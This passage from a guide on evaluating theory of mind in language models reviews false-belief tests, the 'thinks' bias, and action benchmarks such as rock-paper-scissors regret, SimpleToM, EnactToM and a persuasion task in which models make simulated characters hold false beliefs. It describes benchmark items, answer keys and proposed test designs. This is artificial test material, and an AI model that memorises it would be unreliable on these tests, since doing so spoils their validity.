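| Interprets every pronoun from Frog's position | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Interprets every pronoun from Pig's position | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answers "Frog" | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Guesses | 33% | 33% | 33% | 11% |

The test still allows one shortcut, because Pig always comes first in the story, Frog second and Dog third. A model could learn to match a quoted "I" with the first name and a quoted "you" with the second, and score 100 per cent without tracking who was speaking to whom. The field labelled "Current" in Ekekezie's scenarios creates the same weakness.

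To block the shortcut, the evaluator can vary the order in which the story introduces the puppets. For example, "Frog leans over so that Pig can whisper to him" names the listener first. The evaluator can also add another conversation before the whispering starts, such as Dog telling Pig about the weather.

All these items test interpretation. To test production, the evaluator can tell the model that Pig said to Frog, "You get the car", and ask how different characters would report this without quoting. Frog should tell Dog, "Pig said that I get the car." If Dog overheard, he should use "you" when reporting it to Frog, and Pig should use "he" when reporting it to Dog. Frog gets the car in every report, so the pronoun depends only on who is speaking and who is listening.

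### Building and reporting a full set

Three names can fill the three roles in six ways. With three pronouns and two forms of speech, one story yields 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 items, and each name is the right answer equally often. Using both a helpful and a misleading context for each item, as Oğuz and colleagues did, doubles that to 72. A misleading context might include the detail that Pig never lets anyone else have the car.

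The evaluator should use new names and stories, since both Oğuz datasets are public and later models may have trained on them. The evaluator should also shuffle the answer options and check the answer key by hand, because an error like the one in the samples for "tomorrow" can cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

Testing a model on many different stories is more informative than testing it on many versions of one story. Ekekezie ran 600 trials per model setting by repeating ten scenarios, in three versions each, 20 times. He warns that these trials do not establish how a model would do on other scenarios. If a model makes no errors on ten independent stories, its true error rate could be as high as 26 per cent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval). If it makes no errors on 60, that upper limit falls to about 5 per cent.

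A group of adults should answer the same items. If nearly all of them agree with the answer key, it is fair to score the model against that key. If they disagree with each other, as English speakers did over Irie's "this" and "that", the evaluator should compare the model's answers with theirs or drop the item.

The report should give a separate score for each combination of word, form of speech and context, because a single average would hide failures like those with "tomorrow". It should also give the exact model version, the date, the reasoning setting, the wording of the instructions and the human results. Suppose a model matches people on "I" and "you" in every combination but follows the context on "here". Its use of "I" and "you" is correct, but its use of "here" is not yet evidence that it understands other minds.

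## Asking the model what other people believe

The puppet task can't show whether a model knows what other people believe, so an evaluator also needs belief questions.

The standard false-belief story is no longer a sufficient test. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, both people and models made almost no errors on it, even in newly written versions. These stories are so common that a model could learn the usual answer, so the evaluator should also use slightly altered stories that have a different answer.

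### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

In February 2023, Kosinski (2023) released the first version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, which argued that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. Asked to complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent.

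That same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) presented four small changes to this story and four to another, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. Each change made the original answer wrong, but GPT-3.5 still gave it.

| Change to the story | Model's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
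| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
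| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark tells John he is going to move the cat | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplication questions but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the easy answers, and it would be silly to credit it with 99 per cent success at multiplication.

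Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of his 40 tasks, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. Later work supports him on transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such implications removes many of the errors. But a model doesn't need to know about materials to work out that Mark thinks the cat is in the box, since he put it there.

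Kosinski also made his own test harder. In the revised version, each task has a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed copies of all four, with the two locations or the contents and label swapped. For each of the eight stories, the model answers one question about the facts and one about a character's belief. It must get all 16 answers right to pass the task.

The November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 90 per cent of the original tasks. It solved 60 per cent after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20 per cent after he added controls that also required it to recognise true beliefs. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 per cent. Kosinski compares the lower score to that of six-year-olds, though researchers usually score children less strictly.

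### How much a model can learn from text

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* how much of this ability a system could learn from patterns in language. They tested 41 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 12 stories about a moved object.

Each story had 16 versions. The character either saw the move or missed it, and the last sentence said either where the character "thinks" the object is or where the character goes to look for it. The researchers also varied which location the story mentioned first and which it mentioned last. This gave 192 passages, each of which broke off just before the final location. The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible endings:

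log odds = log P(original location) − log P(new location)

The log odds should be positive if the character missed the move and negative if the character saw it.

For 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on what the character had seen. The best models chose the right location 74.5 per cent of the time and the average model 56.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and about 82.7 per cent for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

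Trott and colleagues also tried to predict the answers of 613 people from each model's log odds. For every model, adding whether the character saw the move improved the prediction, which would not happen if the patterns the model had learned fully explained people's answers. So a system can learn something about beliefs from text, but these models had not learned enough to account for how people answer. The study left out the leading commercial models, which may well do better.

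### The word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models and analyzed the results for true and false beliefs separately. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, and much of the difference depended on the word "thinks".

The table shows results for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of its initial training. The model's training data are public, and the researchers had checked that the stories were not in them. Size is the number of parameters in billions, and "balanced" is the average of the two scores before it.

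| Size | "Goes to get": false belief | True belief | Balanced | "Thinks": false belief | True belief | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 77.1% | 51.0% | 29.2% | 75.0% | 52.1% |
| 7 | 4.2% | 100% | 52.1% | 56.2% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| 13 | 54.2% | 89.6% | 71.9% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 56.3% |
| 32 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 79.2% | 97.9% | 35.4% | 66.7% |

The 13-billion-parameter model would score 93.8 per cent on a test that used only false beliefs and the word "thinks". But when the character had watched the object being moved, the model still chose the original location 81 per cent of the time. It was mostly responding to the word "thinks", not to what the character had seen. It distinguished the two cases much better when the wording was "goes to get".

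Ullman's results show a similar effect. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer a probability of 99 per cent when the sentence was about where Mark "thinks" the cat is, but only 54 per cent when it was about where he "will look".

This bias probably arises because English speakers often use "thinks" for beliefs they doubt. If you know that Bo went to the store, you would normally say that Alex "knows" it rather than "thinks" it. A model could learn from text that "thinks" often goes with a mistaken belief. People show the bias too, and Trott and colleagues found that its size in people was near the middle of the range for models. Language statistics might therefore explain people's bias about "thinks", even though they don't fully explain people's sensitivity to what a character has seen.

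Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed the 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity directly. They measured how that activity differed between "thinks" sentences and matching action sentences, then added the difference while the model read an action sentence. The model became more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, as if the sentence had contained "thinks".

Training models to follow instructions reduced the bias somewhat, while training them to reason made it stronger. The researchers suggest that the bias may interfere with real reasoning about beliefs, so a model that shows the bias may still have that ability. Evaluators should therefore ask each belief question both with and without "thinks".

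### Whether reasoning makes the answers more reliable

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four of these models on new stories based on Ullman's changes, because newer models might have seen the originals in training. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "Nike shoes" on the label himself. A model got full marks only if both its answer and its reasoning were right.

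Claude earned 71 per cent of the marks with reasoning on and 50 per cent with it off. With reasoning on, it lost marks only on stories with transparent containers and stories with an object on top of something. The other reasoning models also did badly on these. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes seem trivial only to someone who can picture the scene.

The wording of the stories may partly explain the wrong answers. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. In Ullman's version of this change, the character looks around the room, but this story mentions only that Adu comes in. If he hasn't looked around yet, "on the chest" is a reasonable answer to where he will look for the flower. The paper gives no human scores for these stories, so it's hard to know how many people would have agreed with the answer key.

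De Haan and colleagues interpret the improvement as greater robustness, meaning that reasoning helps a model find answers it could already reach but doesn't give it a new way to think about minds. One example fits this reading. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes his box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it noted that Jake had put the toys in himself and corrected its answer.

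To test the idea further, they propose giving models many attempts at each question and counting it as passed if any attempt succeeds. This would show little for a question with two possible answers, because a model guessing at random would be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9 per cent of the time. The evaluator would also need to check the explanations.

The gain in robustness also doesn't extend to every kind of story. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results on stories about moved objects for OpenAI's o3-mini, a model whose reasoning effort can be adjusted.

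| Reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

More reasoning made o3-mini almost perfect on false beliefs, but only by making it more likely to attribute a false belief to everyone, so its average did not improve. With more reasoning, the larger o1 improved from 37 to 49 per cent on true beliefs and stayed above 95 per cent on false ones.

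Newer models do much better on a harder test called FANToM, in which people join and leave a conversation and so miss different parts of it. A model passes a conversation only if it correctly answers every question about who knows what. GPT-4 scored 12.3 per cent in 2023. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 per cent in a rerun on a fifth of the test, compared with 87.5 per cent for people.

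Some of the remaining errors are real, such as when Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that a man who joined late had heard a story told before he arrived. Others are arguable. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as "Elena", and the model concludes that he thinks Nina heard what Elena heard. The answer key marks this wrong, but it may be the better answer.

### "I believe" and "James believes"

When a user says "I believe", the model has to both interpret a pronoun and recognise a belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models with questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" and with the same questions about James or Mary. The correct answer is yes even if p is false, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", because the question is about the belief. The models scored 54.4 per cent in the first person and 80.7 per cent in the third.

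The November 2025 published version of the study covers 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the models were less likely to acknowledge a belief if it was false. The table shows by how much.

| Models | "I believe" | "Mary believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

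In the newer models, the problem had almost disappeared for Mary's beliefs but not for the user's. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that these models were 95 per cent accurate on false beliefs stated in the third person and 62.6 per cent accurate on those stated in the first.

The models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief, which suggests that they had learned to correct users' mistakes even when the question was about something else. They probably did not have trouble with the word "I". An evaluator could check this by varying the pronoun independently of who holds the belief.

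| Who holds the belief | With "I" | With a name |
|---|---|---|
| The user | "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" | "My name is James. James believes that p. Does James believe that p?" |
| Someone else | "James said, 'I believe that p.' Does James believe that p?" | "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?" |

The model should do badly on both questions in the top row if it is correcting the user, and on both questions in the "I" column if the pronoun is the problem.

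Even a perfect score here would be weak evidence of theory of mind, because each question states the belief outright. In the story of Maxi's chocolate, the child has to work out what Maxi believes from what Maxi saw. Low scores still matter in practice. A doctor may need to know about a patient's belief precisely because it is false, and an assistant that only corrects the error doesn't help much with that. All the models in the study are now old, and newer ones may score differently.

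### One story in four versions

We can build a better belief test from the example of Mara's keys. Tom puts them in a round clay pot on the hall table, puts the lid on and goes to work. While he is out, his flatmate moves them to a square clay pot next to it and puts the lid on. Tom comes home and looks at both pots. Where does he think the keys are?

| Version | Change | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
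| False belief | None | Round pot |
| True belief | Tom watches his flatmate move the keys before he leaves | Square pot |
| Altered physical detail | Both pots and their lids are clear glass | Square pot |
| Told the truth | His flatmate texts him that the keys are now in the square pot, and he believes it | Square pot |

Each version catches a different shortcut. The next table shows which versions a model would get right using each strategy.

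| Strategy | False belief | True belief | Glass pots | Text message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out what Tom has seen and been told | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Names the pot where the keys are | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Names the pot where Tom put them | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Checks only whether Tom saw the move | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Also checks whether anyone told him | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
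| Also checks what he can see now, but not what he was told | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

A model that always names the pot where the keys are will get 75 per cent, so the evaluator should give credit for a story only if all four answers are right. A model that guesses between the two pots will get all four right one time in 16.

The versions with glass pots and a text message both add something to the original story, so a model could still learn the shortcut of answering "the square pot" whenever it notices an addition. Two more versions would catch this. In one, the pots are glass but Tom is still at work when the evaluator asks the question. In the other, the flatmate texts Mara instead of Tom. The right answer in both is the round pot, so with these additions each pot is the right answer in three of the six versions.

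Every version also needs a control question about where the keys really are. The belief question should come in two forms, "Where does Tom think the keys are?" and "Which pot will Tom open first to get them?", so that the result doesn't depend on the word "think". The evaluator should also repeat everything with the two pots swapped.

If a model fails only with the glass pots, the evaluator can add a sentence saying that Tom sees the keys through the glass. If the model then answers correctly, it probably had trouble with transparency rather than belief. As with the pronoun items, the evaluator should use many different stories and have people answer them too.

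### What a full pass would support

A model that passes every version, across many new stories and both forms of the question, can say what others believe, at least in short stories about where things are. Its answers depend on what people have seen, can see now and have been told, and none of the shortcuts in the table would explain them. That is much better evidence than a perfect score on the standard false-belief story. Passing doesn't show that the model could keep track of six people over a long conversation, which is closer to what FANToM tests.

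A full pass also wouldn't show how the model gets its answers. Kosinski thought that if models pass these tests, we must either credit them with theory of mind or doubt the tests we use on people. Ullman rejects that choice and argues that a test can be valid for children even if a machine could pass it in some other way, because children learn from far less language and we have reason to think their minds are built differently. He also worries that any published set of variations will become training data. A model could then learn to handle each kind of change, including glass pots and text messages, without learning anything more general about beliefs. Evaluators should therefore keep some kinds of change private. For example, Tom might feel the weight of the keys when he picks up the square pot.

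Finally, every question in the set asks the model directly about Tom, so answering them all correctly wouldn't show whether the model would take his beliefs into account when texting him.

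## Testing whether the model acts on what others know and believe

A model that correctly says where Tom will look for Mara's keys may still send him a useless message. An action test scores only the outcome, so working out what Tom believes can raise the model's score only if it affects what the model does.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to predict what others will do "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt to them "functional theory of mind". They argue that testing prediction alone is reasonable with people, who normally act on their predictions, but not with language models, which often don't.

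They measured adaptation by regret, the number of points a player loses by not making the best possible response. Over T rounds,

regret = (r\*₁ − r₁) + (r\*₂ − r₂) + … + (r\*_T − r_T)

where r is what the player earned in a round and r\* is what the best response would have earned.

In their simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The best response wins every round, while a player who chooses at random averages 0 points, so its regret (the shortfall from the best response) averages 1 point per round.

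| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 predicted almost all of its partner's moves but played hardly better than chance. The DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers, played very well but was poor at predicting its partner's moves when asked. All these language models are now obsolete, but their results show that a model can be good at either prediction or adaptation while being poor at the other.

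The simple program in the top row learned which moves paid off and counted how often its partner made each move. It could not represent beliefs, so a player can win this game without theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care whether a model adapts, not whether it explicitly represents its partner's mind. But a test for theory of mind needs a partner whose behaviour depends on what it has seen or heard.

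### SimpleToM and the gap between awareness and behaviour

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. The model only answers questions and never acts, but the questions about paying require it to take Mary's ignorance into account without being told about it.

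| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on each question. GPT-4o scored far lower on the last one, so it was consistently judging Mary by something other than what she knew, probably what the reader knows. "Reasonable" is a little ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea whether or not Mary knows about the mould. However, Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent across the three questions, so the wording probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's low score.

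Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about awareness raised its score from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judgement. The model could evidently take Mary's ignorance into account, but often didn't do so without the reminder. A general instruction to think step by step raised its judgement score only to 39.4 per cent. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. The right answer is that the neighbour will offer to help, but GPT-4o reasoned at length about how dangerous the snake was and concluded that the neighbour would keep away.

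These scores are also dated, since the newest model in the table came out in August 2025, but researchers are still working on the gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) starts from this gap and uses these stories as one of four benchmarks. It describes leading models as scoring below 50 per cent on behaviour and below 25 per cent on judgement, which is true of GPT-4o but not of o1-preview or GPT-5.

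Four studies from 2026 put models in situations where they had to act. None tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest models tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, from earlier in the year, and two of the studies tested nothing newer than 2025 models.

### Giving someone a false belief

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief story by telling the model what the characters should end up believing and letting it move people and objects around a simulated building. One goal is for the laptop to end up at reception and Olivia in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room. The model can achieve this by bringing Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sending Olivia to the cafeteria, and only then taking the laptop to reception.

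The researchers placed 120 such goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. Six models attempted all of them. Forty people did 15 tasks each, so each task had one human attempt. The models also answered questions about a story in which the same goal came about, and passed only if they got every question right. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

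| | Passed by answering questions | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| People | Not tested | 54.8% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions best, but GPT-5 was more than twice as good at acting, so an evaluator who used only the questions would have chosen the wrong model. GPT-5's answers also only weakly predicted whether it would succeed at a particular task. It succeeded at 82 per cent of the tasks whose questions it had passed, and at 73 per cent of those whose questions it had failed.

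GPT-5 did better than people, but the comparison is uneven. People used a drag-and-drop display because they had done unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot, and they had to pass two practice tasks to take part. The models' scores varied more than people's across settings. Moving a task from a hotel to a wedding doesn't change its logic, so the models were probably responding partly to surface details.

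The most likely shortcut is to show the person the object in one place, send the person away, and then move the object. This recipe works here because characters obey every instruction and believe exactly what they last observed. Inventing it requires some understanding of belief, but a model may be able to follow it without that understanding. An evaluator could check whether a model is only following the recipe by adding characters who sometimes hear about the move later, because the recipe fails when they do.

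### Choosing the same word without talking

A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to make it. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, built a game around this idea. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word. In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows the other player's profession.

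| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | "Stitches" | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | "Scalpel" | The surgeon has only her own profession to go on, and the tailor knows what it is |
| Neither player | "Bicycle" | It favours neither profession |

This is a good design because the words and professions stay the same while the players' knowledge changes. Each player also learns from the prompt what the other knows, and so can reason about it.

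The researchers tested 14 models on ten sets of words. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time when one or both players knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most other models agreed on the expected word only about 20 to 30 per cent of the time when one player knew more than the other. Two players choosing at random would agree on it one time in 16, so these models weren't guessing. The usual mistake was for the better-informed player to overlook the other's ignorance.

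A model can find "stitches" by looking for the word most closely associated with both professions, so success when both players know everything is weak evidence of social understanding. Copies of the same model may agree because they share the same tendencies, which pairing different models would prevent. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage because it wrote the sets of words.

Rocca and colleagues leave a human baseline to future work, but the game needs one, particularly when neither player knows the other's profession. A surgeon who sees "fabric" on the list might guess that her partner works with cloth and choose "stitches", which would be thoughtful but isn't the choice the researchers expect.

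### Working together in a simulated house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of model agents household jobs that no agent could complete using only its own information. An agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in but be barred from the room, and it could send only a few messages. In one failed attempt, an agent sent the cabinet's number only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one.

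The benchmark has 150 standard tasks and 150 hard ones. The researchers ran each task three times with each of seven models, and asked the agents afterwards what their partners knew. No model completed any hard task in all three runs, but the models passed an average of 45 per cent of the belief questions.

That comparison overstates the gap because it uses a strict measure for actions and a lenient one for answers. If runs were independent, a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each run would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000. The table gives the seven models' average single-run score on both measures.

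| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Passed the belief questions | 19.1% | 45.0% |

The gap between answering belief questions and completing tasks is still large on hard tasks, but there is none on standard tasks. One of the Gemini models completed 39.2 per cent of standard tasks and passed 27.5 per cent of belief questions. The hard tasks may exaggerate the gap. A coding agent wrote them from examples, 90 per cent of which were tasks that earlier models had failed to complete (80 per cent for the standard tasks). Choosing examples because models failed to complete them, rather than because models answered the belief questions wrongly, tends to produce tasks on which models act worse than they answer. The reported percentages and margins of error also correspond to 40 tasks of each kind, not 150.

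The limit on messages prevents models from taking the shortcut of telling everyone everything. Models could also take a shortcut by following hints in the private information about whom to tell. When the researchers relaxed their check for such hints, the completion rate rose from 26.7 to 43.5 per cent. The main results include no human scores, so we can't say how well a team of people would do under the same restrictions.

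### Outguessing an opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had models compete, whereas in the other three studies they had to inform, mislead or agree with someone. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The participant was always the employee and played 150 rounds against a program that adapted to the employee's choices. In a separate experiment, participants played rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths.

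The study compared 251 people with 2,099 "agents", which were repeated runs of models from just four families. GPT-5 did about as well as people in the inspection game. In rock-paper-scissors, it outperformed people against every opponent and did best against the most sophisticated one. But the models could see a list of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three or four seconds. The data date from August to October 2025.

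Some models also played the inspection game with a prompt that made them predict the employer's choice before making their own. All of them earned more with the prompt, but not always because they predicted well. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance. DeepSeek chose to work in 1.4 per cent of rounds without the prompt and 39.6 per cent with it. Much of the gain may have come simply from becoming less predictable.

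The researchers also looked for the strategy behind the choices by fitting several mathematical models of how people play. The model that best fitted GPT-5 in the inspection game describes a player who considers how their own choices will change the opponent's expectations. But a simulation of such a player changed its choice in 43 per cent of rounds, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5. The same kind of simulation came close to people's behaviour on every measure the researchers checked.

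Even a perfect fit would not show that the player attributes beliefs to its opponent. The opponent is a program following a formula, so a player can win by spotting patterns in the last ten rounds.

### The own-experience test

Psychologists who study apes and infants have long faced the same problem of telling whether their subjects understand other minds or only respond to behaviour. A chimpanzee may beg from a person who is facing it and ignore one with a bucket over her head. The chimpanzee may understand that the second person can't see, or it may have learned that people whose eyes are visible hand over more food.

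In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to test whether a chimpanzee judges what people can see or has only learned how they behave. The chimpanzee first wears two pairs of goggles that look equally dark from outside but have different-coloured frames. It can see through only one pair. It then meets people wearing the goggles. It has never watched anyone else wear them, so it can't have learned how wearers behave. If it begs only from people in the see-through pair, it must be using its own experience to judge what they can see.

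Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2011) used this idea with 18-month-olds in *Do 18-Month-Olds Really Attribute Mental States to Others?* Some infants tried on an opaque blindfold, and others tried on one that looked the same but was see-through. All of them then watched an adult wear a blindfold while a toy was removed from its hiding place. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked to where the adult would search if she had not seen the toy being removed. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues reported a similar result in 2019 for great apes that had experienced either an opaque or a see-through barrier. Both studies measured where the subjects looked, and researchers disagree about how much such eye movements show.

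The design excludes rules learned by watching how other wearers behave, the explanation that most other tests leave open. It doesn't exclude every simple rule, because a chimpanzee might learn "I can't find things when I wear these" and extend that to others without any notion of seeing.

An evaluator could give a model agent two document viewers with invented names, Brint and Solva, instead of goggles. Brint silently leaves out anything written in red. The model can discover this omission by practising with both viewers on documents whose full contents it already has. It has no manual and never sees anyone else use the viewers.

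A partner then has to follow instructions in a new document, and the model learns only which viewer the partner is using. The model can send a warning, which loses the team 1 point, and the team gets 3 points if the partner follows every instruction. If a crucial line is in red, the model should warn a partner who uses Brint but not one who uses Solva. If that line is in black, both viewers show it, so a warning is unnecessary. The evaluator should swap the two names in half the runs so that the model can't work out the answer from the name alone.

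A language model's experience with Brint is just more text in the conversation, and its training data includes many stories about people who missed something and had to be told. Passing would therefore show that the model can apply a newly discovered fact to someone else's view, but not that it learned about seeing in the way an infant might. The evaluator can run another version that states what Brint leaves out. A model that passes only that version has trouble learning from its own use of the viewer, but may have no trouble considering the partner's view.

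### A worked action test

The example of Mara's keys can serve as a complete test. At first, Tom thinks that the keys are on the hall table and that he should post them to Mara's flat. Then his flatmate puts the keys in a drawer, and Mara decides she wants them sent to her office instead. The model knows about both changes, but Tom knows about only one.

A short program plays Tom, who is about to stop at home for five minutes. The model can send him one of two ready-made messages, "The keys are in the drawer" or "Post the keys to Mara's office", and he can't reply. Tom acts on the message and on what he has seen and heard. The model earns 1 point if the keys reach Mara's office.

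| What Tom already knows | Message | What happens | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys are in the drawer | Office | He posts them to the office | 1 |
| The keys are in the drawer | Drawer | He posts them to the flat | 0 |
| They should go to the office | Drawer | He posts them to the office | 1 |
| They should go to the office | Office | He finds the table empty | 0 |

The story should say that Tom was tying his shoes in the hall when his flatmate moved the keys, or that he was on the call when Mara gave the new address, but never what he "knows" or "thinks". It should also mention him with both changes, for example by adding that he had already left for work when the other happened. Otherwise the model could choose the change that the story doesn't link to his name. In some stories he should be in the room but asleep.

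In the matched control, the model doesn't need to track what Tom knows. The story has the same two changes and the same two messages, but a courier collects the keys while Tom is at work. The courier follows a printed job sheet with one detail up to date and the other left blank, and the model only has to send the message that fills the blank. The sheet lacks the location in half the control stories and the address in the other half, independently of what Tom has learned.

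| Strategy | Tom collects the keys | Courier collects the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Sends whatever the recipient lacks | 100% | 100% |
| Sends whatever Tom lacks | 100% | 50% |
| Fills gaps on the sheet but ignores what Tom has learned | 50% | 100% |
| Always mentions the drawer | 50% | 50% |
| Mentions the latest change | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |

The figure for the latest change assumes that each change comes last in half the stories of each kind. The best response always earns 1 point, so regret is 1 minus the score. A model that always mentions the drawer has a regret of 0.5 per story. As with the belief questions, the evaluator can pair the two versions of each story and give credit only if the model gets both right, which a model that guesses would do one time in four.

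The evaluator should also ask where Tom will look for the keys and where he will post them, but in a separate conversation. Asking beforehand in the same conversation might serve as a reminder, like the one that helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People should take the test too, playing the model's part with the same story in front of them and no time limit.

### Whether failures come from weak planning

A model could correctly identify what someone believes and still fail an action test because it is bad at planning. The evidence suggests this happens. Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B its partner's next move in rock-paper-scissors, and its regret was still 0.238 per round, compared with 0.083 for a simple program that wasn't told the move. Since the model had been given the move, its mistakes can't have come from failing to understand its partner.

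The newer studies show similar signs. Slater and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks fell by more than half with each added goal. Rocca and colleagues found that in many failed games, the models' written reasoning had correctly tracked what both players knew.

Juneja and colleagues tried to remove the problem by running every candidate task with all private information revealed to all the agents, and keeping only the tasks that agents could then complete. This was sensible, because without the check 51 per cent of the tasks were impossible even with full information. They also examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to problems such as withholding information or messaging the wrong partner. But sharing all the information also removes the need to decide whom to message, when, and what to leave out, so an agent that fails once the information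 is private may still be failing at that part of the planning.

In the test with Tom, the model chooses once between two messages, so it has little to plan. The courier version requires the same choice. A further version makes the diagnosis clearer by stating Tom's beliefs outright, for example that he knows about the drawer but still thinks the keys are going to the flat.

| Tom's beliefs left to infer | Tom's beliefs stated | Courier | Likeliest explanation |
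|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Weak planning, or misunderstanding the task |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | Can fill a gap on a form but doesn't fit a message to a person's beliefs |
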